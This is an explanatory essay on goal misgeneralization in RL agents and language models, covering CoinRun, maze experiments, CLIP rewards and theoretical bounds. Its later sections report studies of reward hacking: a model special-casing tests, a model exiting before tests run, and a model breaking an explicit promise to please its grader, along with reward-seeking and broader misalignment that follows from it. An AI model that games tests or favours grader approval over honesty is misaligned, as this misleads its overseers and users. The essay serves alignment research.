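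One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system might learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. The two predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A better engineer would narrow this gap, but only by being right about code outside the training set, which can't be checked from the training labels.

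### Where the argument stops

All of this assumes that the two rewards agree on the training transitions. A pretrained reward and a hand-written one usually do not, and the differences affect the policy. The CoinRun rule gives 0 until the agent reaches the coin, whereas a similarity score such as CLIP's gives a number at every step, with errors that depend on lighting, background and camera angle.

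Pretrained rewards could favour either the intended goal of reaching the coin or the proxy of moving right. If the score increased whenever the coin was clearly visible, it might strengthen the connection between the coin and reward. But a score for progress through the task would probably rise steadily as the character moved right, which would reward the proxy directly. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they provide more frequent reward than the intended goal. We can't tell which goal a pretrained reward will favour from its accuracy.

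Friedl and colleagues study a system that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that is optimal in all situations gives the answers the evaluator would approve, including the wrong ones. Optimality in all situations is a very strong assumption that real agents do not meet, but the result shows that a flawed evaluator can remove the ambiguity about the learned goal by ruling out the intended one.

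Engineers can also use a reward outside training. They might train several policies and keep the one a judge scores highest on new levels, or have a judge check the agent's actions after deployment. In both cases, the judge scores situations that training left out, so its accuracy there matters.

An engineer can check an ordinary training run by recording the transitions, scoring them with both the pretrained reward and the hand-written one, and seeing where the scores differ. If they hardly differ anywhere, the pretrained reward is unlikely to have changed the learned goal much.

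### When only a few training levels separate the goals

In the original CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. A more varied environment would probably have a few levels with the coin elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this as a proxy-distinguishing shift. A level counts as distinguishing if pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than a constant $C$, where all returns lie between 0 and 1. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and rises to $\beta$ after deployment.

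Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume that it produces a policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy optimally after deployment and falls short of the best intended return by more than $\beta C$.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy optimally in every level, and in the distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than $C$. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, which is the largest possible return. Averaging over levels gives

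$$\text{loss in training} \le \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{loss after deployment} > \beta C.$$

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. After deployment, 90% of levels are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.8.

| | Share of distinguishing levels | Loss in each of them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |
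| After deployment | 0.9 | more than 0.8 | more than 0.72 |

The loss in training is half the tolerance, so an engineer watching the training curve would have no reason to worry. After deployment the policy loses most of the available return.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A policy that always pursues the intended goal is also within the tolerance, and training might produce that one instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is a separate problem, which Brown and Young approach through the agent's training history.

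The same arithmetic shows how a larger share of distinguishing levels helps. If a policy's average loss in training is at most $\varepsilon$, its average loss in the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a share of $\alpha = 1\%$, this limit is 2, which rules out no policy, because the loss cannot exceed 1. With a share of 10%, the limit is 0.2. This rules out a policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level, but may still allow one that follows the proxy in a fifth of them.

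A longer or more efficient training run can also help by reducing $\varepsilon$. A pretrained reward that made learning faster could therefore improve the learned goal without being more accurate. But reducing $\varepsilon$ helps only if training includes some distinguishing levels. When $\alpha$ is 0, the theorem applies even with $\varepsilon = 0$, so a policy that is perfect in training may still pursue the proxy.

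### How many distinguishing levels does ordinary training need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three simulated maze environments, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give reward. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

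For each environment they varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training here means drawing levels at random from a fixed mix. (They also tested methods that look for levels where the policy falls far short of the best possible return, which have a theoretical guarantee and did better in most cases.) They then measured the return in 256 distinguishing levels. The table adds the CoinRun result of Langosco and colleagues:

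| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| CoinRun | Run to the right | 2% (smallest share tested above 0%) |

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in fewer than 2% of levels might have been enough, so that figure is not a threshold in the same sense. Saying that 2%, or about 2,000 levels, avoided the failure is also slightly generous, because the agent's choice of goal improved further when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more levels.

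The agents with low returns could still solve mazes, but they were going to the wrong place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this by scoring the same policies on the proxy goals, which they had never used in training. In distinguishing levels, the agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy. These agents also performed well in ordinary levels.

The 10% figure represents a lot of experience. Ordinary training in the cheese-in-the-corner maze lasted 200 million steps, with 128 steps in each sampled level. At a share of 1%, the agent trained in about 15,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, for about 2 million steps in total. The reward in those mazes was correct and reached the policy, but the agent still misgeneralized. Apparently the correction was too small compared with the training in mazes where going to the corner worked.

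Longer training helped a little. In the dish environment, at a share of 0.1%, the failure gradually disappeared when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training had diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than most of the level-seeking methods had done in 200 million.

The type of distinguishing level matters as well as the number. In their own maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This makes sense if a mouse that first heads for the corner and then looks around loses little when the cheese is nearby. In the theorem's terms, the share of distinguishing levels would be high but $C$ would be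 small.

Another experiment in the dish environment shows most directly that the reward does not determine the goal. The agent observes a stack of grids, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues had marked the dish's position on six of them and the cheese's position on only one. When they marked the dish on one grid instead, keeping the reward and the task the same, ordinary training became fairly resistant to the failure, even with small shares of distinguishing levels. The 1% threshold in the table is therefore specific to this combination of reward, levels and observations, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to a robot or a language model.

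### What a better reward could add

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that engineers can train in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A pretrained reward could improve reliability there, but it does not create the levels.

Suppose a programmer gives a CoinRun agent 10 points for reaching the end of the level, instead of for collecting the coin. In the original training levels, a perfect judge of coin collection would give almost the same rewards as this rule, so replacing the rule with the judge would change very little. If 2% of the levels had coins elsewhere, the rule would reward the wrong behaviour in those levels, while the judge would still reward collecting the coin. The judge would then probably improve the learned goal, since the learned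 goal improved when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels and used a correct reward.

This works only if the judge gives clearly different scores to the two behaviours in the levels that matter. In the drawer experiments, opening the wrong drawer lowers Robometer's average score by only about 0.03. Adding more training situations with two drawers would not increase that penalty.

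## When several goals fit the reward, what decides which one is learned?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still look nearly perfect in training, but their theorem does not predict which policy training will produce. The best evidence on that comes from small mazes, where researchers can vary an agent's whole training history and then measure which goal it pursues. Language models complicate the question because getting a good score can itself become a goal.

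### Coloured shapes in a maze

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each containing one object, such as a red cross. The agents saw the maze as an image. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Four shapes and three colours gave 12 possible objects, and one agent trained on each for 3 million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis used the 12 original agents and the 96 copies, 108 in all. Further agents, trained with an extra object in the maze that earned no reward, brought the total to 298.

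For an agent trained only on red crosses, "reach the cross", "reach the red thing" and "reach whatever is there" all earn the same reward. The tests separated these goals by offering two objects at a time from a set of 24, including some with a colour or shape that had never earned a reward. A single score per object summarizes these agents' choices well, so Brown and Young could average the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as redness, to see how much each agent valued it.

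Shape usually influenced what agents later pursued more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. Training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another feature it had never trained on, apparently because the network did not fully distinguish the two.

The reward does not explain this pattern, since it was 1 for reaching the red cross whether the agent was pursuing the colour or the shape. Brown and Young suggest that the type of network explains it. Their agents used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to generalize by shape. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow diagonal line generalized by colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. Which feature an agent learns to pursue probably depends on the particular shapes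 and colours as well as on the network.

### Earlier goals persist

Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued that feature more than they would have after training on the second object alone. They also valued the second object's new feature much less, apparently because the value they had already learned interfered with learning a new one.

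Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object is a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that records which features it has, and its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. If the maze contains only one object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

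The method then simulates training on the ten numbers. It adjusts $w$ to raise the predicted chance of reaching the goal object, with a bonus of strength $\tau$ for randomness, which stops the value from growing forever. The adjustment is always in the direction $S^{T}\phi$ and ends when $v = 1/\tau$. If a stage of training runs to completion, its overall effect is therefore

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi.$$

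Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among the object's features.

A simplified case shows why old goals persist. Suppose the fixed level is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over and every value starts at 0. The formula then gives these values:

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
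| Black cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the cross shape is already worth 2 when the second stage begins. A black cross therefore needs only 2 more points to reach 4, and these are split equally between shape and color, so black ends up with 1 instead of 2. Red keeps its full value because no red object appears in the second stage, so the agent is never penalized for going for one. The agent then values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4. Offered both, it would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training was entirely on black crosses.

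Changing $S$ reproduces the preference for shape. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, training on a red cross gives the shape a value of 3.2 and the colour 0.8. The agent would then choose a black cross over a red ring about nine times in ten.

The real model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared its predictions with how often each agent reached one object, the other, or neither, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The model predicted these frequencies better than every alternative they tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. After fitting the 57 numbers using only agents with one stage of training, they could also predict the preferences of agents with two.

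However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Order clearly matters in some cases, but across all the agents it explains much less than which objects they trained on. The study is also limited to one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training history. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which is reasonable for coloured shapes but may be a poor fit for a goal like "tidy the kitchen without breaking anything".

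### How a head start grows

Salience and earlier training both give some goals a head start. A small calculation shows how much this can matter even when the reward treats two goals identically. Suppose a policy initially pursues the intended goal in 10% of attempts, a proxy in 20% and nothing useful in the other 70%. Either goal earns a reward of 1, and an aimless attempt earns 0. Give each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$, with the probability $p_i$ of choosing it proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $r_i$ is the option's reward and $J$ is the average reward, the policy gradient changes the score at the rate

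$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the agent learns about an option only by trying it. The proxy starts out twice as common as the intended goal, so its score rises twice as fast, which increases its lead. By the time 99% of attempts earn the reward, the policy pursues the proxy in 92% of all attempts and the intended goal in 7%.

The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. Under the exact reweighting by reward that Luo and colleagues used to explain the drawer experiments, the two goals would keep their original ratio and finish at 66% and 33%. The initially rarer goal doesn't catch up in either case. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer dynamics in the training of language models, where the starting point is everything the model learned before reinforcement learning.

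A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, if it tends to accompany something that does. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts shows the trait, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the average rewards with and without it. Under exact reweighting, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\eta} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $\eta = 1/\beta$ increases as training moves further from the starting policy. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of the equation in reinforcement learning. In one of them, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers assigned some actions a trait that was merely correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked the changes closely.

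If no action had the trait at the start, the trait's share stayed at zero. The same limit applies to good behaviour. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, so training can strengthen the reasoning as well as the answer. A 2025 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tested whether this could cause bad behaviour even if every answer in the training data was good. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of filtered outputs. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model received no rewards and did no exploring.

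The researchers gave the model coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. To produce the training data, they added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model hacked in 28% of its attempts. They sampled ten attempts per problem, kept honest solutions and used a language model to filter out remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest answers.

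Before training on these examples, the researchers deleted the instruction that encouraged hacking, so the model saw only an ordinary request followed by reasoning and an honest solution. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model. A control model, trained on honest solutions with the instruction kept, hacked less often than before.

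The effect was nearly as large as that of ordinary training on only hacks. One reader called this comparison unfair because the ordinary training had kept the instruction that encouraged hacking. A model trained that way may learn to hack when told to, rather than to hack in general.

Other readers suspected that the reasoning was to blame. It included a mention of the test cases in half of the training examples, a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and a remark that one was wrong in 20%. So the labels were perfect for the answers but not for the reasoning. Training on the answers alone would be a good test of this explanation, and the researchers agreed that it was worth doing.

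The researchers also tested whether a hidden signal in the data fully explained the effect. Through subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data written by a model with the same origins, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. Every model, however, hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. A hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot explain this difference, although it may have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself, where the increase was largest.

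The implications for reinforcement learning are less clear. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of every step that led to a good outcome, including reasoning steps, so a similar effect is possible. (Some researchers conclude that reward is better understood as strengthening whatever computation produced it than as setting an objective.) But ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt to generate attempts and to train on them. The control model was trained this way too, and its hacking decreased. The researchers themselves say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

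The experiment also differs from CoinRun because its test problems came from the same distribution as its training problems. The model went wrong even without a new kind of situation.

### When the judge's approval becomes the goal

Whenever a judge scores an agent, "get the judge's approval" is one of the goals that fit the reward. If the judge is accurate, an agent with this goal earns exactly as much reward as an agent whose goal is to do what was intended.

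Seeking the judge's approval is an unusually hard proxy to remove. An engineer who suspects that an agent has learned to run to the right can add levels with the coin elsewhere. But if the judge scores the new levels correctly, approval-seeking is still rewarded in full. If the judge makes mistakes that the agent can predict, approval-seeking is rewarded even more, as Friedl and colleagues found. More varied training therefore penalizes approval-seeking only when the agent is wrong about what the judge will reward, and the agent may respond by getting better at predicting the judge.

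A small network that controls a simulated robot probably has no representation of a judge, so it can't realistically learn to pursue the judge's approval. It may learn to do whatever the judge rewards, such as opening any drawer, but that is ordinary outer misspecification. Large language models are different because their training data includes a lot of text about how companies train and grade language models.

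Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's output, such as a judge or an automated test of code. "Belief" here just means information from training that influences what the model does.

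Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed the grader rewards, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed. To change the belief, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what the grader rewards. The documents did not describe how any AI model responds, since the fine-tuned model might then have just imitated the description. They did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because models often recognize this as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that.

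Even then, the result can be ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. So the documents also gave another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and the other party prefers the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use $f$, the measure of reward-seeking is

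$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive number means that the model agrees with the grader. Using log-odds instead of the plain difference $R_1 - R_2$ avoids understating an effect when a rate is already close to 0 or 1.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

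They then studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either group against a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader, although its size varied between evaluations.

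The most worrying result concerns honesty. In this task, the model has made an explicit promise and has to break it to complete its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates, each based on about 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
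|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, 87% is close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Instead, learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they all discussed honesty at length. Comparing the two copies with each other removes much of this side effect, whereas comparing either with the original model would have been misleading.

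### How general is reward-seeking?

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results may be right, because the two models differ in many ways, presumably including how much reinforcement learning they received. But it is too early to assume that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

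Training on invented documents may also change what a model says without controlling what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 such documents to teach Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this position in debates. But when the researchers later trained it with reinforcement learning in an environment it could hack, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

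This objection to Højmark and colleagues is weaker than it may seem. They measured how the model behaves now, not how it will generalize from later training, and a shallow belief would probably make the two copies more alike. Their documents could still favour one party for some unrelated reason, as they acknowledge.

One proposed reason that reinforcement learning may favour approval-seeking is that modern training is varied. Suppose a model divides a fixed amount of practice evenly among $N$ kinds of task. A habit that works in only one kind gets $1/N$ of the practice, whereas "work out what the grader wants and do it" gets practice in all of them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided that training was diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was roughly a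 straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more formal. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure those pressures. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

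But doing what the user intended also works across many environments, at least when the graders are accurate. Varied training environments should therefore favor both reward-seeking and doing what the user intended over narrow habits, without determining which of the two is learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training about equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

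### What would a better reward change?

Jose and Stastny's main experiment lets us directly compare improving the reward with changing something else. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for instance by making the program exit before any test ran. It learned to cheat almost every time. It also showed more misalignment on tests unrelated to coding, such as one in which a trading assistant can benefit from framing a human colleague. When the researchers made the reward more accurate by closing the loopholes, misalignment stayed low.

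But a change to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The researchers repeated the original training with an added statement that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Although the loopholes and the reward were the same as before, the model generalized differently because the prompt had changed what cheating meant.

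This technique, called inoculation prompting, is not yet dependable. Jose and Stastny mention that another group found no measurable benefit from it on the models it tested. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that the technique may sometimes strengthen reward-seeking while tying it to particular features of the training environment. If so, the scores would be low partly because the researchers' tests lacked those features.

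A better reward therefore helps most where the existing one rewards the wrong behaviour. In Brown and Young's mazes, the reward was already correct, so a perfect judge could not have made an agent trained on red crosses favour the colour over the shape. That would require changing the mazes, perhaps by adding blue crosses that give no reward. Similarly, a correct reward for reaching black crosses does not remove an earlier attraction to red objects if no red objects are present.

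When the proxy is approval, the judge's accuracy matters more, because each predictable mistake rewards the model for putting approval first. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A judge that caught the hacks would remove that incentive, but even a flawless judge would only make seeking approval and doing what was intended equally rewarding again. Which goal the model learned would then depend on what it had learned before, how the prompts framed the task and which kind of reasoning it happened to try first.

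## Does a policy take on the concepts of the model that rewards it?

CLIP can match the word "coin" to coins in photographs, drawings and video games, wherever they appear in the picture. An agent with this ability might be less likely to confuse collecting coins with running to the right. Whether training an agent on CLIP's scores gives it this ability depends on how the agent is connected to CLIP.

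In the simplest arrangement, the policy starts with random weights and gets only a number from the pretrained model. A policy can also receive the pretrained model's output as an input while it acts, which lets it respond to that output in new situations. Finally, the policy may itself be a pretrained model, such as a language model that another language model judges. It may then have the relevant concept before it receives any reward.

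A policy seems to learn very little of a concept from a numerical reward alone. Agents that use CLIP while acting generalize better, but there is no good evidence that they absorb what CLIP has learned. When one language model judges another, some traits pass from the judge to the policy, though the known effects are mostly small and have little to do with goals.

### How much can a reward convey?

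Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives an upper limit for policy gradient methods. Suppose the agent does not know the reward function $R$, which could be any of a large set. After one attempt $\tau$, the policy gradient update has the form

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_w \log P_w(\tau),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt scored than expected. $S$ depends on what the agent did, and the agent acted before it received the reward, so $S$ reveals nothing about $R$ that the training history $h$ had not already revealed. Any new information about $R$ has to come through $A$:

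$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(A; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(A) \;\le\; \log_2 B$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, $H$ is entropy, and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. If the reward is pass or fail, each attempt conveys at most about one bit, however large the network is. In one of the company's experiments, a language model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the run conveyed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

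The real figure is usually lower. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts gets about 0.08 bits from each, and one that never succeeds gets none.

Even so, 40 kilobytes would be plenty for choosing a goal from a list, since ten bits are enough to single out one goal among 1,024. The difficulty is that they have to be the right bits. Let $Z$ stand for whether the designer wants the agent to reach the coin or the end of the level. In the original CoinRun levels, the two goals earn the same rewards, so

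$$I(A; Z \mid S, h) = 0$$

for every attempt, however many the agent makes.

A CLIP reward gives a number at every step, which raises the limit on how much information the reward can convey. If the scores had eight distinguishable levels, each step could convey three bits, and a 500-step attempt could convey 1,500. In practice, successive pictures look alike and their scores barely differ, so most of this capacity goes unused. With enough varied pictures, an agent could perhaps reconstruct much of CLIP's scoring, in the way that engineers train small models to copy large ones. But the pictures all come from the agent's own training levels. The critic in CoinRun was trained to predict reward from such pictures, and its predictions came to depend on the wall.

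Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, because an agent that also learns to predict its surroundings could get more information from each attempt. But the extra information would be about the surroundings, not about what the designer wants.

The same reasoning may explain why agents that learn from scratch need so much practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, points out that such agents have to learn how to see, how to act and what to aim for from the small amount of information in the reward. Little of that information seems likely to go towards learning a general concept of a coin.

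### An agent that consults CLIP while it acts

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, instead made CLIP's score one of the policy's inputs. They tested it in CoinRun and in two of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues had built to produce goal misgeneralization, so their results bear directly on the claim that pretrained rewards improve the learned goal.

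Their agents did not learn by trial and error. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The experts were reinforcement learning agents, which supplied 500 recordings for CoinRun and 1,000 for the mazes. For each picture in a recording, Kim and colleagues computed its CLIP similarity score $r_t$ with a sentence, such as "The goal is to collect the coin." They then added up the scores from each step to the end of the recording:

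$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

The network learned to predict the expert's action from the last few pictures together with $R_t$. During a test there is no recording, so nobody knows the future scores. The agent instead starts with a high target, the 90th percentile of the returns in the recordings, and subtracts each new score as it goes:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t$$

CLIP therefore keeps scoring pictures throughout the test, and its scores affect what the agent does next. In effect, the agent has an extra sensor that responds to how well the scene matches the sentence.

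Kim and colleagues also adapted CLIP to the game by training small additional layers on the recordings. One training objective made the score track how many steps remained before the goal. The other made the embeddings useful for working out which action the expert had taken between two pictures, which discourages them from depending on the background. Because the coin was at the right-hand end in every recording, the adapted score could have become a measure of progress to the right. But it worked better than the original score when the coin was moved, so any such effect did not outweigh the benefits of adapting it.

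The scores are success rates, as a percentage of the success rate of an expert trained in the test levels. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent scored 63% with the original CLIP and 72% with the adapted one. With the adapted CLIP, it scored 36% in a maze where the cheese had moved from its usual corner, and 41% in a maze where it had to choose a red line over a yellow gem.

These scores were clearly better than those of InstructRL, an agent that receives its instruction as text. InstructRL got the same sentence about collecting the coin, and a model pretrained on pictures and text processed both the sentence and the pictures for it. It still often failed to collect the coin, so pretrained features and a clear statement of the goal were not enough. This makes sense, because the sentence was the same in every CoinRun recording, and an input that never changes cannot help a network predict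 which action the expert will take. CLIP's score, by contrast, changes as the character moves.

The form of the signal seems to matter more than its content. Kim and colleagues also tested agents that received a picture of the goal from the test level. An agent that used the similarity between this picture and its current view as a reward did better than one that received the picture directly as an input. The agent with only a sentence and CLIP's score did about as well as the agent that used picture similarity as a reward.

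### Did the agent absorb the concept or only consult it?

The strongest sign that CLIP's concepts were guiding the agents is how well the agents handled a new instruction. Kim and colleagues trained them to collect yellow coins, then replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and changed the instruction to match. The agents scored 77% with the original CLIP and 79% with the adapted one, compared with 64% for InstructRL. They had not been trained to collect gems, so the improvement over InstructRL presumably came from CLIP's scores.

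The 64% suggests that an agent can reach many of the gems without much help, perhaps by bumping into them on the way to the end of the level. There was also only one object to find. In a harder test, a maze contained a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line, and the instruction was to find the red diagonal line. InstructRL scored 21%, and the agents using CLIP scored 33% and 38%. An agent that always reached one of the three objects, but chose it at random, would score about 33% if the expert nearly always succeeded. The CLIP agents probably reached an object less reliably than that, so their choices may have been better than chance, but we can't tell from success rates alone.

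An agent can follow CLIP's score without absorbing CLIP's concepts. If an agent received its distance from the coin at every step, it would probably also find coins in new places, but that wouldn't show that it had learned what a coin is. To test for absorption, researchers could replace CLIP's scores with a constant, or with scores from an unrelated recording, while testing the trained policy. If the agent still went to the coin, the concept would have become part of the policy. The experiments described here don't test this, because the reward model was always running.

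Kim and colleagues compared the policy's internal states in successful and failed attempts at the same CoinRun level, over the last ten steps of each. For each step in one attempt, they found the step in the other with the most similar internal state, then searched back the same way. They counted the step as a match if the search returned to within one step of it. Successes and failures matched at 35% of steps for InstructRL but only 6% for the agent with the adapted CLIP, so the agent with CLIP distinguished them much better. But CLIP's score is one of this agent's inputs, and its internal states could differ simply because the score presumably differs between an attempt that ends at the coin and one that ends elsewhere.

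It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from pretraining. Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller reward model that they trained from scratch on the recordings, using the same two objectives:

| Environment | Adapted CLIP, training levels | Adapted CLIP, test levels | From scratch, training levels | From scratch, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90% | 72% | 77% | 62% |
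| Cheese maze | 75% | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Line maze | 64% | 41% | 23% | 38% |

In CoinRun, pretraining was worth about ten points in the test levels, although the model trained from scratch did about as well as the original CLIP. In the mazes, the differences in the test levels were only three or four points, which is small given the variation between the three training runs. Yet in the training levels, pretraining raised the scores from around 20% to around 70%. It apparently made the agents much better at the familiar mazes without making them much more likely to reach the right object in the new ones. (Training and test scores are relative to different experts, which may be why the from-scratch agents seem to do better in the test mazes.)

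In the last experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cup. The cup was always on one side of a line in the 100 training demonstrations and always on the other side in the test. The agent with the adapted CLIP succeeded in 51% of attempts, compared with 20% for an agent without CLIP. The original CLIP gave no improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest that picking up a cup requires finer control than a game does. The improvement from the adapted CLIP is useful, but it is weak evidence about goals, because a robot that fails to grasp a cup in a new place may simply lack the skill, and the experiment does not show that it was pursuing a different goal.

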